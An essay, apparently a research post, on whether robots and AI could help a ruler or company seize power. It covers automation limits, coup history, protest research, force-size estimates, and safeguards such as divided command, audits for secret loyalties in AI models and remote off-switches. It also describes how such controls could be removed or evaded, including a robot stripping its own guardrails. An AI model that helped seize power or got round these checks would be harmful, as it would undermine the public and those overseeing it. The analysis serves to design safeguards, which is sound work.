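The number of people a robot owner needs could also depend on how often the robots break down. Suppose someone has a million robots, each breaks down once a week, and a technician can repair four a day. About 143,000 robots would fail each day, so the owner would need about 36,000 technicians working every day. If each robot failed once a year, about 700 would be enough. Someone trying to seize power could probably find 700 loyal technicians, but finding 36,000 would be harder, and any of them could sabotage the machines.

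Shops may provide the best evidence of how reliable robots are, because some are open 24 hours a day. IT之家 reports that the Chinese company Galbot has moved its pharmacy robots from trials to everyday operation, and that running them continuously exposes faults that laboratory tests miss.

### The work an automated industry would need

Binder asks which jobs people would still have to do if an economy made only what it needed to build more machines. Such an economy could do without waiters, teachers and lawyers. He broke the remaining occupations into tasks and weighted each task by the number of people who do it. A third of this work needs movement and skilled hands. Of that third, half is in factories, 32% is outdoors and 18% is maintenance and repair.

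| Kind of work | Share of all the work | What machines can already do | What is still hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible from a computer | About 53% | Software does a growing part of the paperwork and planning | Running a whole plant without staff |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Driverless taxis run in more than ten American cities, and driverless trucks in mines | Each new city needs its own maps and software |
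| Reading instruments and inspecting parts | 8% | Fixed sensors, and drones that carry them | Judging unusual readings |
| Manual factory work | About 16% | Repeated motions, and some picking of loose parts | Cables and other floppy things |
| Manual outdoor work | About 11% | Digging and lifting, usually with a driver | Laying pipe, tying steel bars and bolting frames |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% | Light chores, slowly, under remote control | Cramped places where nobody can see the part |

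Factory work is the easiest manual work to automate, because engineers can redesign the building and the product to suit the machines. One exception is fitting bundles of wires, which people still do almost entirely by hand. Machines can cut, strip and join wires, but none can lay a whole bundle through a product. Robots are full of wires, so this is an obstacle to having robots build robots.

Outdoor work is rougher but less delicate. Binder is optimistic because no AI could have controlled a general construction robot, so nobody has had reason to build one. He admits he has not gone through construction task by task, so his confidence comes mainly from a general impression.

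Repair is a small part of the work but the hardest to automate. Each breakdown is different, and the faulty part may be behind a panel in a machine designed for human hands. A new factory could avoid some of this difficulty by using parts that a robot can replace whole, then repair on a bench.

Binder guesses that if AGI arrived tomorrow, a few per cent of the work would still be beyond today's machines, and they could do a larger part only awkwardly. This seems reasonable, but it assumes an AI that can do any remote job. With less capable AI, people would still have to do many more tasks, including diagnosing faults, which Binder expects AGI to handle.

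The last few per cent of work still left to humans also matters more to someone trying to seize power than to an economist. If an industry that now needs 100,000 workers automated 95% of its work, it would still need 5,000 people. They would be expensive to replace and could stop production, so each would have far more bargaining power than the workers who had lost their jobs.

### Do robots need hands like ours?

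Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba, argues that today's humanoid robots will not learn human dexterity. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, which people use constantly, for instance to feel a glass slipping before they could see it move. Robot makers mostly train their machines on video and records of joint positions, which leave out what the person demonstrating the task felt. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, summarised Brooks as saying that we lack even the sensors to collect this touch data.

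Binder agrees that no robot hand comes close to a human one but argues that most work doesn't require a hand that good. People can do most tasks in mittens, if slowly. People with numbed fingertips fumble and grip too hard, but they can still lift a full glass without spilling it. Some people who have lost their arms farm, weld and do construction work with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers on a cable with almost no sense of touch. Engineers can also bolt a welding torch to a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't have to hold it.

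Recent results support Binder on what robots can do without touch. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published household challenges that he thought were beyond current systems. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence completed most of them using robots with cameras and simple grippers. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" such robots. He had expected that they would need a sense of force to fit a key into a lock or spread peanut butter, but more video demonstrations were enough. He has since set harder challenges, which robots have yet to complete.

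Brooks's argument is still persuasive for work that cameras can't see, such as plugging in a connector at the back of a cabinet. DeepMind's low scores with five-fingered hands also suggest that copying the shape of a human hand doesn't reproduce its skill. In the July tests, two-fingered grippers had a 74% success rate in general picking and placing, while the five-fingered hands had much lower rates on most of their harder tasks.

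The weak point in Binder's comparison is that a person with a hook has a human mind and has usually practised for years. The hook shows that crude hands are enough for a very capable controller, but not that they are enough for a robot whose AI has at best a manual worker's practical sense, and perhaps much less when something unexpected happens. So even if Brooks is wrong about what bodies can do, he could still be right that robots will remain clumsy for years.

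### Brains or bodies

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited today mainly by their software. If she is right, an update could make thousands of existing robots useful at once. Owners would have to wait longer if the main limit is hardware, because better robots would need to be designed and then manufactured.

One comparison supports her. A person wearing a headset has steered 1X's NEO, slowly and clumsily, through loading a dishwasher and folding laundry. Language models controlling the simulated G1 almost always failed with dishes and never finished with laundry. The comparison is rough because the robots have different hands and only the NEO was physical, but it suggests that at least one humanoid body can already do chores that AI can't yet reliably direct. Robocurve's bottle experiment also supports her, since its results doubled with the same arms and language model.

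Lee agrees that brains matter but thinks robots' bodies are also far behind. He says a typical prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days. The cheapest humanoids now cost less than that, but the comparison with a human body, which can work for decades and heals its own cuts, is still fair. Lee compares the problem to flight. An aeroplane outperforms a bird in many ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch.

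He also expects people and robots to keep sharing jobs. In most factories, a simple arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid and can do 90% of a task, leaving a person only to set a box of parts beside it. An employer who can hire that person has little reason to pay for a humanoid. Honest businesses might therefore stop after automating 95% or 99% of a job. This reasoning applies less well to a would-be dictator, who might pay a great deal to replace the last person.

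### When could AI do without people?

Cotra and Lee disagree about when self-sufficient AI will exist, meaning AI and machines that could maintain themselves and grow in number with no human labour. If a plague killed everyone, such a system would keep the power stations running, repair its robots, mine quartz, make silicon wafers and etch new chips. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

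Their disagreement is partly about how long a working machine takes to spread. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot that can do everything a person can to 100 million or a billion affordable ones at work. He points to the self-driving cars of Waymo, Google's sister company. About a decade ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. The cars now work, but the company will still need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them.

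Cotra would rather extrapolate from production figures. If manufacturers had a robot body that everyone agreed was good enough, and annual output doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000, she would expect it to keep doubling. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but he objects that nobody can predict when robots will stop wearing out their elbow motors.

They also disagree about the unwritten know-how of chip workers, which Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to rebuild if those workers vanished. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge first, because AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. Lee doubts that companies would gain so much from doing this. Chip plants have probably automated most of their routine work already, so the remaining staff are largely there to deal with breakdowns, and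 replacing them would save wages without making the plant much faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from opening more plants, which a shortage of trained people now prevents. That is a good answer for chips, but her forecast also requires companies to automate many less profitable jobs further up the supply chain. She expects general-purpose robots to take over these jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time.

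Cotra's estimate depends on large gains in AI's general intelligence as well as progress in robotics. If AI stayed near human level, she would have much less reason to expect self-sufficiency within ten years, and Lee's date might be more accurate.

A usurper doesn't need self-sufficient AI. Cotra expects weaker milestones to matter more for policy, such as AI that a thousand unskilled people could sustain by following instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks sustaining the AI would take tens of millions of people. He argues that if a thousand were enough, the AI could instead use a few thousand unreliable robots and constantly repair or replace them. A ruler of one country would need fewer people than an AI civilisation would, because the country could keep buying chips and metals from abroad.

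### Months, years or decades

Estimates of how far robots trail software differ widely, partly because they are about different achievements. AI may learn to control robots only months after it can do most office work, since the same language models now lead at both. Playground found that across 21 language models, those that scored higher on coding usually controlled robots better too. This fits Binder's argument that an AI able to do any remote job could also learn to operate machines.

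Replacing most routine factory workers is more likely to take years. Robots capable of the work would still have to become reliable, and even in a boom manufacturers could make only a few million humanoids by 2030. Automating the remaining repair and outdoor jobs could take decades, particularly if AI improves slowly. Lee's evidence is strongest here, because self-driving cars and delivery robots spread slowly after the basic technology worked.

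The years after robots can staff a production line but before they can do everything matter most for power concentration. During that time, a company could grow a large robot workforce under human direction, as the build-up scenario requires, but it would still need technicians and suppliers. A government could still use that dependence to stop a plot.

Results over the next two years should show which estimates are closest.

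| What to watch | Late 2026 | A sign that robots are close behind software | A sign that they are far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks on real robots | One in ten finished, in about 30 minutes each | About nine in ten by late 2027 | About a quarter by late 2027 |
| Factories and warehouses | Mostly proof of concept | Repeat orders for thousands of robots that work without a person standing by | Mostly pilots at the end of 2028 |
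| Repairs | Every few days for a typical prototype, by Lee's description | Months of daily work between repairs | Repairs every week or two |
| People needed to keep AI running | Tens of millions, by Cotra's guess | A steep fall | Little change |

Cotra wants someone to measure the last of these by listing what people and machines each do at chip plants and power stations. She would also track how quickly robot hands improve, and would push back her forecast if general-purpose robotics stagnated. The gains since September make stagnation look unlikely.

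The evidence most likely to change Lee's mind is a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, which he says would be a sign that he was wrong. He says that many cheap, reliable humanoids could do most jobs even with poor hands, if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Shipments have risen rapidly, but mainly to theme parks and shops, where a robot can be popular without doing much work. A similar rise in factory orders in 2027, from customers who had already tried the robots for a year, would be much stronger evidence against his view.

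## Whether robots could replace the people rulers rely on for force

Reliable factory robots would give a ruler workers, but ruling by force also takes people who will guard, arrest and sometimes shoot. Many warnings about robots assume that soldiers and police restrain rulers because they can refuse orders, and that robots would obey. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth told Harvard's Belfer Center that the idea of rulers depending on cooperation goes back to Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent action. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that she mostly expects AI to concentrate power by softer methods than robot armies.

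History only partly supports the assumption. Soldiers have sometimes refused to attack their fellow citizens, but soldiers also carry out massacres and most coups.

### How few soldiers a coup takes

According to the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, 472 (54%) of the 880 coups launched between 1945 and early 2026 succeeded. A coup need not last long to count as a success. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who keep a similar list, require the plotters to hold power for only seven days.

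Coups can succeed with very few soldiers. *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa* (Baynham, 1986) reports that 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, in 1966. Dowse puts the army at about 14,600, which would make the rebels an even smaller share. Joseph Mobutu took the Congolese capital with 200 men in 1960, and 60 paratroopers removed the ruler of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

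Forces as small as 60 soldiers have deposed rulers because the rest of the army didn't fight them. An army might fight robots, though, so the same number of robots might not be enough to depose a ruler.

### Why officers join coups they dislike

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to explain why armies so often give way to a few hundred rebels. He used data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, along with 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He concluded that officers mostly back the side they expect other officers to back.

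Singh's model is a standard problem in game theory called the battle of the sexes. Suppose two officers each command half an army. One prefers the president and the other prefers the plotters, but neither wants a civil war. Each officer scores 2 if both back his favourite, 1 if both back the other side, and 0 if they split. If p is the chance that the other officer will join the coup, the officer who prefers the president does better by joining too when

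p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2

which is true whenever p is above two-thirds. The scores are only an illustration, but they show how a loyal officer could sensibly join a coup he dislikes.

Plotters therefore hurry to the radio station. On Singh's theory, they should use the broadcast to announce that they have already won, rather than spend time arguing that their cause is just (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). Singh's interviews also suggest why most coups kill few people. Officers told him they didn't want to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause (The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*).

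Both reviews accept that expectations matter but think Singh neglects other causes. Seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station and still lost, because President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers had begun to favour a revolt until the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered the army to crush it. So officers' expectations of each other depend partly on whom they think everyone ought to obey.

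### What changes when machines hold the guns

Soldiers in a coup may change sides to protect their careers or because they hear on the radio that the other side is winning. A robot obeys whoever its software recognises as its commander. Plotters with 500 obedient robots would therefore know that all of them would stay, which they could never know about 500 men.

But the plotters would lose their main advantage if the rest of the army also consisted of robots. Ghana's 500 rebels could win against a much larger army because most of its soldiers could be persuaded or intimidated. If the other 9,500 had been robots loyal to Nkrumah, the rebels would have had to defeat them in battle or take over their command system. Robots throughout an army would make coups harder for most officers, but much easier for the person who controls the commands. That person would usually be the ruler, who would have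 little to fear from other generals. Since coups cause most regime changes, a dictator with such an army might stay in power for a very long time.

Armies will probably mix people and robots for many years, and the people will still try to guess what everyone else will do. A robot unit could make that guess much easier. If every officer believes the palace robots will fight for the president whatever happens, each has a good reason to stay loyal and to expect the others to do the same. A few hundred robots might then deter an army of thousands from turning against a ruler.

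A losing commander might also fight longer, because he would be sacrificing machines instead of his own soldiers. Coups with robots could therefore be bloodier for civilians than most past coups.

### Soldiers who refused and soldiers who fired

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They had far more force than their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, who was in the Russian parliament building. As Orbach recounts, Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that officers and soldiers were abandoning the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, called off the attack on parliament at the last moment, and soon lost. They never found out whether the soldiers would have refused. If their troops had been robots, the plotters would have had much less reason to doubt their obedience, and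 might well have attacked.

Before the paratroopers' coup in Dahomey, the country's ruler, General Christophe Soglo, had been using army units to break strikes. Baynham writes that one of his officers, Major Kouandété, objected to this and used his troops to depose Soglo. A robot unit would presumably have broken the strike. But soldiers' freedom to disobey also let 60 men replace a government by force.

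In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his soldiers against protesters in Beijing, but his refusal did not stop the Chinese government from using force. Crowds also blocked the first troops that the government sent into the city in May. The government court-martialled Xu and found other commanders. On the night of 3 June, their troops shot their way towards Tiananmen Square, killing hundreds of people and possibly thousands.

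Soldiers may restrain a ruler even less when their victims are foreign to them. After Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, its army destroyed the armed resistance within about five years, and almost a third of the Timorese population died. A ruler with a large army can often find some soldiers who will obey a terrible order. With robots, he would not have to look for them, or risk word of a refusal spreading while he looked.

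### What happens when security forces change sides

The best-known figures on how often resistance campaigns succeed come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Small movements that governments crushed early are missing from the data, so the real success rates are probably lower.

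Large-scale disobedience by soldiers or police multiplied a nonviolent campaign's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 46. That would raise a 10% chance of success to about 84%, although the estimate comes from only 94 campaigns. For violent campaigns, disobedience had no statistically significant effect.

The comparison doesn't prove that disobedience caused the victories. The data record whether security forces changed sides but not when, so some soldiers may have joined a movement because it was already winning, as Singh's theory would predict. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that they couldn't establish cause and effect. They had expected nonviolent campaigns to win over more soldiers than violent ones do, but found no significant difference.

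Later research explains part of this by separating the ways soldiers disobey. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and joining the other side are more likely in violent campaigns. Shirking may be what a ruler would most like to eliminate, because a policeman who arrives late or lets protesters slip down a side street is hard to catch and punish. A robot wouldn't do this on purpose, and its records would show where it had been.

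Even so, robots would block only one of the ways protest succeeds. Security forces changed sides in 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so almost half succeeded without their defection. Stephan and Chenoweth write that in many of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians and officials withdrew their support but the security forces did not. A ruler with robot police would still have to worry about civil servants, power-station workers and foreign governments, unless machines had replaced the workers too.

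Soldiers who abandon a ruler may also want power for themselves. In Dawson College's *Changing sides doesnt always make for transformation* (2017), Chenoweth uses Egypt to question whether such defections always bring real change. Egypt's army let President Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011, then overthrew his elected successor two years later.

Rulers can discourage disobedience without robots by dividing their security forces into separate specialised services. In research summarised by Peace Science Digest, moderate division cut the likelihood that an average country's forces would defect in a given year of protest from 76% to 14%. If that is right, rulers who have already divided their forces would gain less from robots than rulers who depend on a single army.

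### How many robots it would take to hold a city

Seizing a palace takes a few hundred soldiers, but controlling a hostile population takes many more. The usual rule of thumb is 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents, which people often trace to Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). A US Army and Marine Corps field manual gives a range of 20 to 25 and says many people treat 20 as the minimum. The count includes local soldiers and police as well as foreign troops.

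A city of 5 million would therefore need

5,000,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 100,000

people, or 125,000 at the top of the range. If the ruler wanted 100,000 robots on duty at every moment, and each spent half its time charging or under repair, he would need 200,000. That is more than five times the number of humanoids that manufacturers shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026.

But this is probably too many, because the rule counts everyone in the force, including people asleep or on leave. Someone who works 42 hours a week is on duty a quarter of the time, so a force of 100,000 has about 25,000 on duty at once. If each robot could do one person's job and worked half the time, 50,000 robots would match them. A country of 50 million would need ten times as many, or 500,000.

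The evidence for the rule of 20 troops per 1,000 residents is weak. Quinlivan based it on only 13 cases, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016). *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) compares later studies that used more data. Three found no significant relationship between the number of troops per resident and who won. Three others did, but two of them found it only when they counted troops in the area of the fighting, and one of those two found no support for a threshold of 20 per 1,000.

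Some governments have defeated rebels with fewer troops than the supposed minimum. Blaha's *Defeating Insurgencies with Minimal Force Ratios* examines such victories in Sri Lanka, El Salvador and Colombia. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* argues that the number of troops needed depends on the strategy, and that protecting and controlling a population takes more than hunting down fighters.

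All these studies are about armed rebellion. Most dictators face nothing like that on an ordinary day, and many countries manage with about three police officers per 1,000 people. At that level, with the same working hours as before, 7,500 robots could cover the city of 5 million. So a ruler might need between several thousand and 200,000 robots, depending mainly on how many people would fight back.

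These calculations treat one robot as equal to one person, which overstates what robots can do. Ukraine's ground robots can hold a position but cannot clear a building, and police work also involves questioning witnesses, searching flats and restraining people without killing them. If it took two robots to do one officer's work, all these numbers would double.

### The people a robot force would still need

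| Work | What machines could take over | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Charging, cleaning and swapping whole parts | Technicians who find and fix unusual faults |
| Intelligence | Watching cameras and searching messages | Informers, and officers who judge whether a tip is true |
| Command | Planning patrols and passing on orders | Anyone who holds the command codes or can change the software |
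| Supply | Driving lorries and moving stores | Parts makers, often abroad, and workers who keep the power on |

Rulers who used robots for force could still depend on technicians, who could refuse to repair the robots. At four repairs a day per technician, a force of 200,000 robots would need about 7,000 technicians at work every day if each robot broke down weekly, but only about 140 if each broke down yearly.

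The robots' reliability also determines how quickly a technicians' strike would work. If each robot broke down at random about once a week, more than 60% of the force would be out of action after a week without repairs. If each broke down about once a year, 92% would still be working after a month without repairs. Soldiers who refuse to shoot can protect a crowd immediately, but technicians who maintain reliable robots might have to strike for months before the ruler noticed much difference, and in that time he could threaten them or train replacements.

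A small group of technicians might find it easier to trust one another and refuse orders together than 100,000 soldiers would. But a ruler can also pay 140 technicians extravagantly and have them all watched. Everyone else would probably be safer if the robots needed many technicians spread across companies and cities, rather than a few living in a guarded compound.

Software engineers could act much faster, since one bad update might stop every robot at once. The ruler would have to trust them more than he now trusts any ordinary soldier, because an engineer who can disable the robots may also be able to take command of them. A cautious ruler might require several people to approve each update, and any one of them could then block it.

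### Robots that refuse unlawful orders

Robots could also make democracies safer. In each of the 472 successful coups since 1945, the people with weapons either took part or failed to stop it. If a country's military robots reliably refused to surround parliament or arrest judges, a rebellious general could not use them in a coup. Forethought expects governments to face pressure to build military AI that follows the law, and thinks this AI should sometimes refuse an order even when a leader insists that the order is legal.

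If robots must obey the law, somebody has to decide what the law requires. Forethought considers training AI to follow the rulings of a committee, much as people follow courts. But if a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the government and legislature, soldiers would probably ignore it. Robots that always deferred to the court would obey, so the judges could stage a coup themselves. Robots that interpreted the law on their own would avoid this danger, but a leader might find a loophole nobody had foreseen.

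Robots that obey the law would also give people little protection where a dictator writes it. The Chinese government had declared martial law two weeks before its troops fired on the crowds in Beijing. A robot that checked only whether an order was legal might have fired too, even though General Xu refused his orders. Law-abiding robots would therefore protect people best in countries that already have good laws and independent courts.

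Soldiers can also be cruel without orders, and a frightened policeman may shoot because he thinks someone in a crowd has a gun. A robot could wait to be sure if its owner were willing to lose it. That depends on its instructions, though, and a ruler who wanted to terrify the crowd would not tell it to wait.

### Crowds, and the few who would resist

Robots might be bad at handling crowds. People can cover a robot's cameras, tip it over or stand around it until its battery runs low. If the robot can respond only by shooting, the ruler has to choose between losing control of the street and ordering a massacre. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that violence against peaceful protesters often backfires by turning the government's supporters and other countries against it. The remaining officials and technicians might change sides after a massacre, even though the robots would not.

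A ruler may never have to face such a crowd if robots can stop the first few people who would resist. Most people in a dictatorship don't protest, because they expect others to stay at home. A small robot force that reliably arrested organisers could maintain that expectation, while ordinary human police handled traffic and theft. Those police could still choose to ignore a protest, but they would be less likely to join it if they expected the robots to win.

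Guarding the ruler would take even fewer robots. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups between 1950 and 2017, found that plotters were more likely to succeed if they captured the leader, and suggests that a presidential guard makes capture less likely. A president would need 400 robots to keep 200 on duty at all times, if half were charging or under repair. At $30,000 each, they would cost $12 million, which nearly any government could afford. Large armies have failed to stop small groups of plotters before, so rulers who fear a coup may buy robots for this job first.

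A guard of 400 robots would protect a president from kidnappers but couldn't run a police state. It would make the most difference where the president's rivals are a few officers and the public is unlikely to rise up. In a country with a large and determined protest movement, the president would still need the human police to come to work.

### Signs that rulers need people less

To measure how far rulers still rely on human enforcers, it would be useful to count all the people, including contractors, that a force needs for each arrest or hour of guard duty. The number of robots would be a poor measure, because each robot might need an operator and a technician. If the number of people needed fell by nine-tenths in a few years, far fewer people would be in a position to refuse orders.

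Another sign would be how governments treat their soldiers and police. Dictators often pay them well and give them privileges for fear of losing them. If a ruler facing unrest cut their pay and dismissed many of them without losing control, it would show that he needed them less than before.

Where the first armed robots go and who commands them also matter. Robots on a border under the army's normal command provide little evidence about a ruler's intentions. Robots that guard the palace, answer to the president's office and get software updates from a company the president controls would be much more worrying, even if there were only a few hundred.

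The clearest evidence would come from a crisis in which human police or soldiers refused an order and robots carried it out. If the robots then kept control of the streets for weeks while technicians and operators were also on strike, the ruler would be much closer to replacing the people he relied on for force.

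## What safeguards could reduce the risk

The people best placed to misuse robots often enforce the rules on their use. A law can stop a hacker or a start-up much more easily than it can stop a president who commands the police. A safeguard's value therefore depends on who could remove it as well as whom it restrains.

| Safeguard | View it mainly serves | Whom it would restrain | Who could remove it |
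|---|---|---|---|
| Divided command of military robots | Robots strengthen those already in power | An officer or president acting alone | A head of state who controls appointments |
| Several independent suppliers | Robots strengthen those already in power | A company head who makes robots secretly loyal | Procurement officials, or suppliers that merge |
| Oversight of factories that could switch to weapons | Robots open a new way to seize power | A company head or a small group | The government |
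| Rules and audits for AI models | Software comes first | Users of the AI, and perhaps its maker | The AI company, perhaps under government pressure |
| Secure updates, specialised designs and limits on strength | Drones and hijacking are the nearer danger | Hackers and foreign states | The manufacturer, and often the owner |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons | Drones and hijacking are the nearer danger | Governments that ratify it | Any government willing to withdraw or cheat |
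| Shared ownership and taxes on capital | Lost bargaining power | Owners who would keep all the income | A legislature, or a ruler who ignores it |

### Dividing control of armed machines

Forethought proposes that no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. An army could give each junior officer a small group of robots, so that a general who wanted to use them all would have to persuade the officers. It could instead let large groups of robots act together but require several people to approve their orders, and perhaps let a court veto unlawful ones.

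If no officer could command more than 100 armed robots, a plotter who wanted 10,000 would need 100 officers to cooperate. Requiring several officials to approve an order could be just as effective. If five must agree and each has an independent 20% chance of going along with a coup, the chance that all five do is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. But their decisions wouldn't be independent if the president had picked all five for their loyalty. The rule would work much better if the legislature and the courts chose some of them.

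Forethought also wants armies to buy robots from several companies that use AI from different developers, so that no single developer could corrupt every supplier's designs. Splitting the purchases may still not protect a government. With three equal suppliers, each would provide a third of the force, and Davidson thought 10% could stage a coup if the rest did nothing. The robots from honest suppliers would therefore need commanders to order them to resist.

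Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch, hard-coded so that it would work even if the robot's neural network misbehaved. But whoever held the switch could also turn off the robots defending the government. Several people could share control of it, though they might then take too long to agree during a coup.

More speculatively, Forethought suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. The army could use them abroad, or at home against invaders and hostile AI systems, but only human soldiers could fight a domestic rebellion. This may be the most valuable of the proposals, because it would preserve soldiers' power to refuse orders where people most need it. A ruler could still get around the ban by calling protesters foreign agents. Robots could also surround a parliament without firing, so the rule would have to cover guarding and detention too.

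### Factories that could switch to weapons

Forethought proposes regulating factories by what they could produce, whatever their owners intend, to stop an owner from converting robot factories to weapons production at the last moment. If a plant that makes general-purpose robots could quickly and discreetly switch to military ones, the government would oversee it as closely as a weapons plant. The same would apply to a fleet of robots that someone could quickly repurpose.

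Inspectors would probably learn more by tracking purchases of explosives and checking what software the robots were running than by visiting the production line. The people who set up the line could also report a plot, and Forethought recommends giving whistleblowers secure channels and protection from retaliation.

None of this would stop a head of state who wanted the factory to make weapons. Forethought therefore recommends that legislators from all major parties receive information about powerful AI projects, and that both the legislature and the executive oversee military research. These measures help only while the legislature can still act on what it learns.

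### Rules for the AI itself

Someone might seize power with software before robots are common, so Forethought also proposes rules for AI models. Companies already write documents describing how a model should behave and train the model to follow them. Forethought wants these documents to require AI to obey the law, to refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security, and to refuse to build secret loyalties into other models. AI that works for a government should not serve a political party's interests.

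Outside auditors with access to the training data and code would search for hidden loyalties. The company would also compute a fingerprint of each finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and store it in several places. Robot owners could use the same method to check that their machines run the approved software. The audits matter too, because a fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that someone added before the company computed the fingerprint.

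A determined chief executive could remove many of these protections. Forethought still expects them to help, partly because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along. That seems right for a chief executive who has never planned a coup, but it is less reassuring when a president is already dismantling other checks.

### Measures against hijackers

The RAND paper by Vermeer and colleagues is about hijacked robots, so its measures mostly protect owners from outsiders. One is to give a robot only the abilities its job requires. A gardening robot would move slowly, a robot that lifts elderly people would have a limited grip, and neither would carry a computer powerful enough to run AGI.

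Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots should accept new software only while plugged into an authorised charging station. The robots would also announce their location, obey radio signals that keep them away from places such as oil refineries, and have a safe way to be shut down remotely. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest that governments could forbid civilian robots to carry weapons. They are firmest that no civilian should be able to buy a robot that combines weapons, general abilities and AGI.

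Few of these measures would restrain an owner. A company can plug its own robots into its own charging stations and install whatever it likes, and the ban on armed robots would leave armies free to use them. Keeping AGI out of robots would make little difference if narrower, less capable AI is enough for a takeover. Owners could also physically remove some of the limits. Alt and colleagues warn that a capable robot may be able to remove guardrails from its own hardware, so presumably an owner could have one robot modify the rest.

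Some safeguards could help a ruler concentrate power. Vermeer and colleagues want authorised people to be able to steer robots away from danger by encrypted radio. If one government office had that access to every robot in the country, whoever ran the office could stop or redirect them all. Leaving emergency control with many owners and local authorities would be safer.

Specialised designs are the main exception, because they also limit what owners can do. A machine that can only lift patients cannot assemble drones. But the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, and Vermeer and colleagues doubt that any broad restriction would avoid economic costs. A ban also needs wide agreement that it is necessary. Malicious builders would ignore it, and honest companies might follow its wording while defeating its purpose.

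They also doubt that inspections could keep up with the number of robots. If an inspector could check ten robots a day, checking a million once a year would take about 450 inspectors, which a large country could easily afford. Checking a billion would take 450,000. Registering large fleets and exempting most household robots would be much cheaper and would focus on the owners most able to seize power.

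### The rules in late 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), so a drone that a pilot steers into its target doesn't count. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically.

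On 4 September 2026, government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement but did not decide whether it should be binding, according to a UN transcript. At the convention's review conference in November, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal.

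Countries settled on two more years of work to "elaborate" an agreement on autonomous weapons, AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports. Experts in the talks may recommend making it binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In October, in a UN General Assembly committee where no country has a veto, 163 countries had backed a call for negotiations.

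There may be a way around the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, points out that the UN must call a negotiating conference open to all countries if 65 or more members support a written proposal. But the countries with the largest arms industries could refuse to sign any treaty the conference produced.

Even a binding treaty might do little to protect people from their own government. The convention covers wars, including civil wars, but excludes riots and similar unrest, so a ruler could comply with it and still send robots against a crowd. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people would help more, because a government that complied would have none to use at home.

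Rules on general-purpose robots are even more limited. Alt and colleagues say the European Union's AI Act treats most uses of advanced robots as high-risk, but they think nobody has good technical ways to meet its requirements for monitoring and human oversight. The Act also exempts systems that serve only military purposes. Existing robot safety standards are mainly about harmful collisions. In the United States, a law from December 2023 bars federal agencies from buying Chinese drones, with some exceptions. It makes the government less dependent on a foreign supplier but doesn't limit how the government uses drones from elsewhere.

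Local governments can sometimes act quickly. In 2022 San Francisco's legislators voted to let the police kill with robots in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after a public outcry.

In the 2022 open letter, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. The pledge doesn't bind competitors, and the signatories can't control everything a buyer does. Since then, China's army has shown off its armed robot dog, and Foundation Future Industries, which did not sign, has said it wants to arm its humanoid. The pledge makes it a little harder to buy a robot from the signatories and arm it openly, but a government can easily find another supplier.

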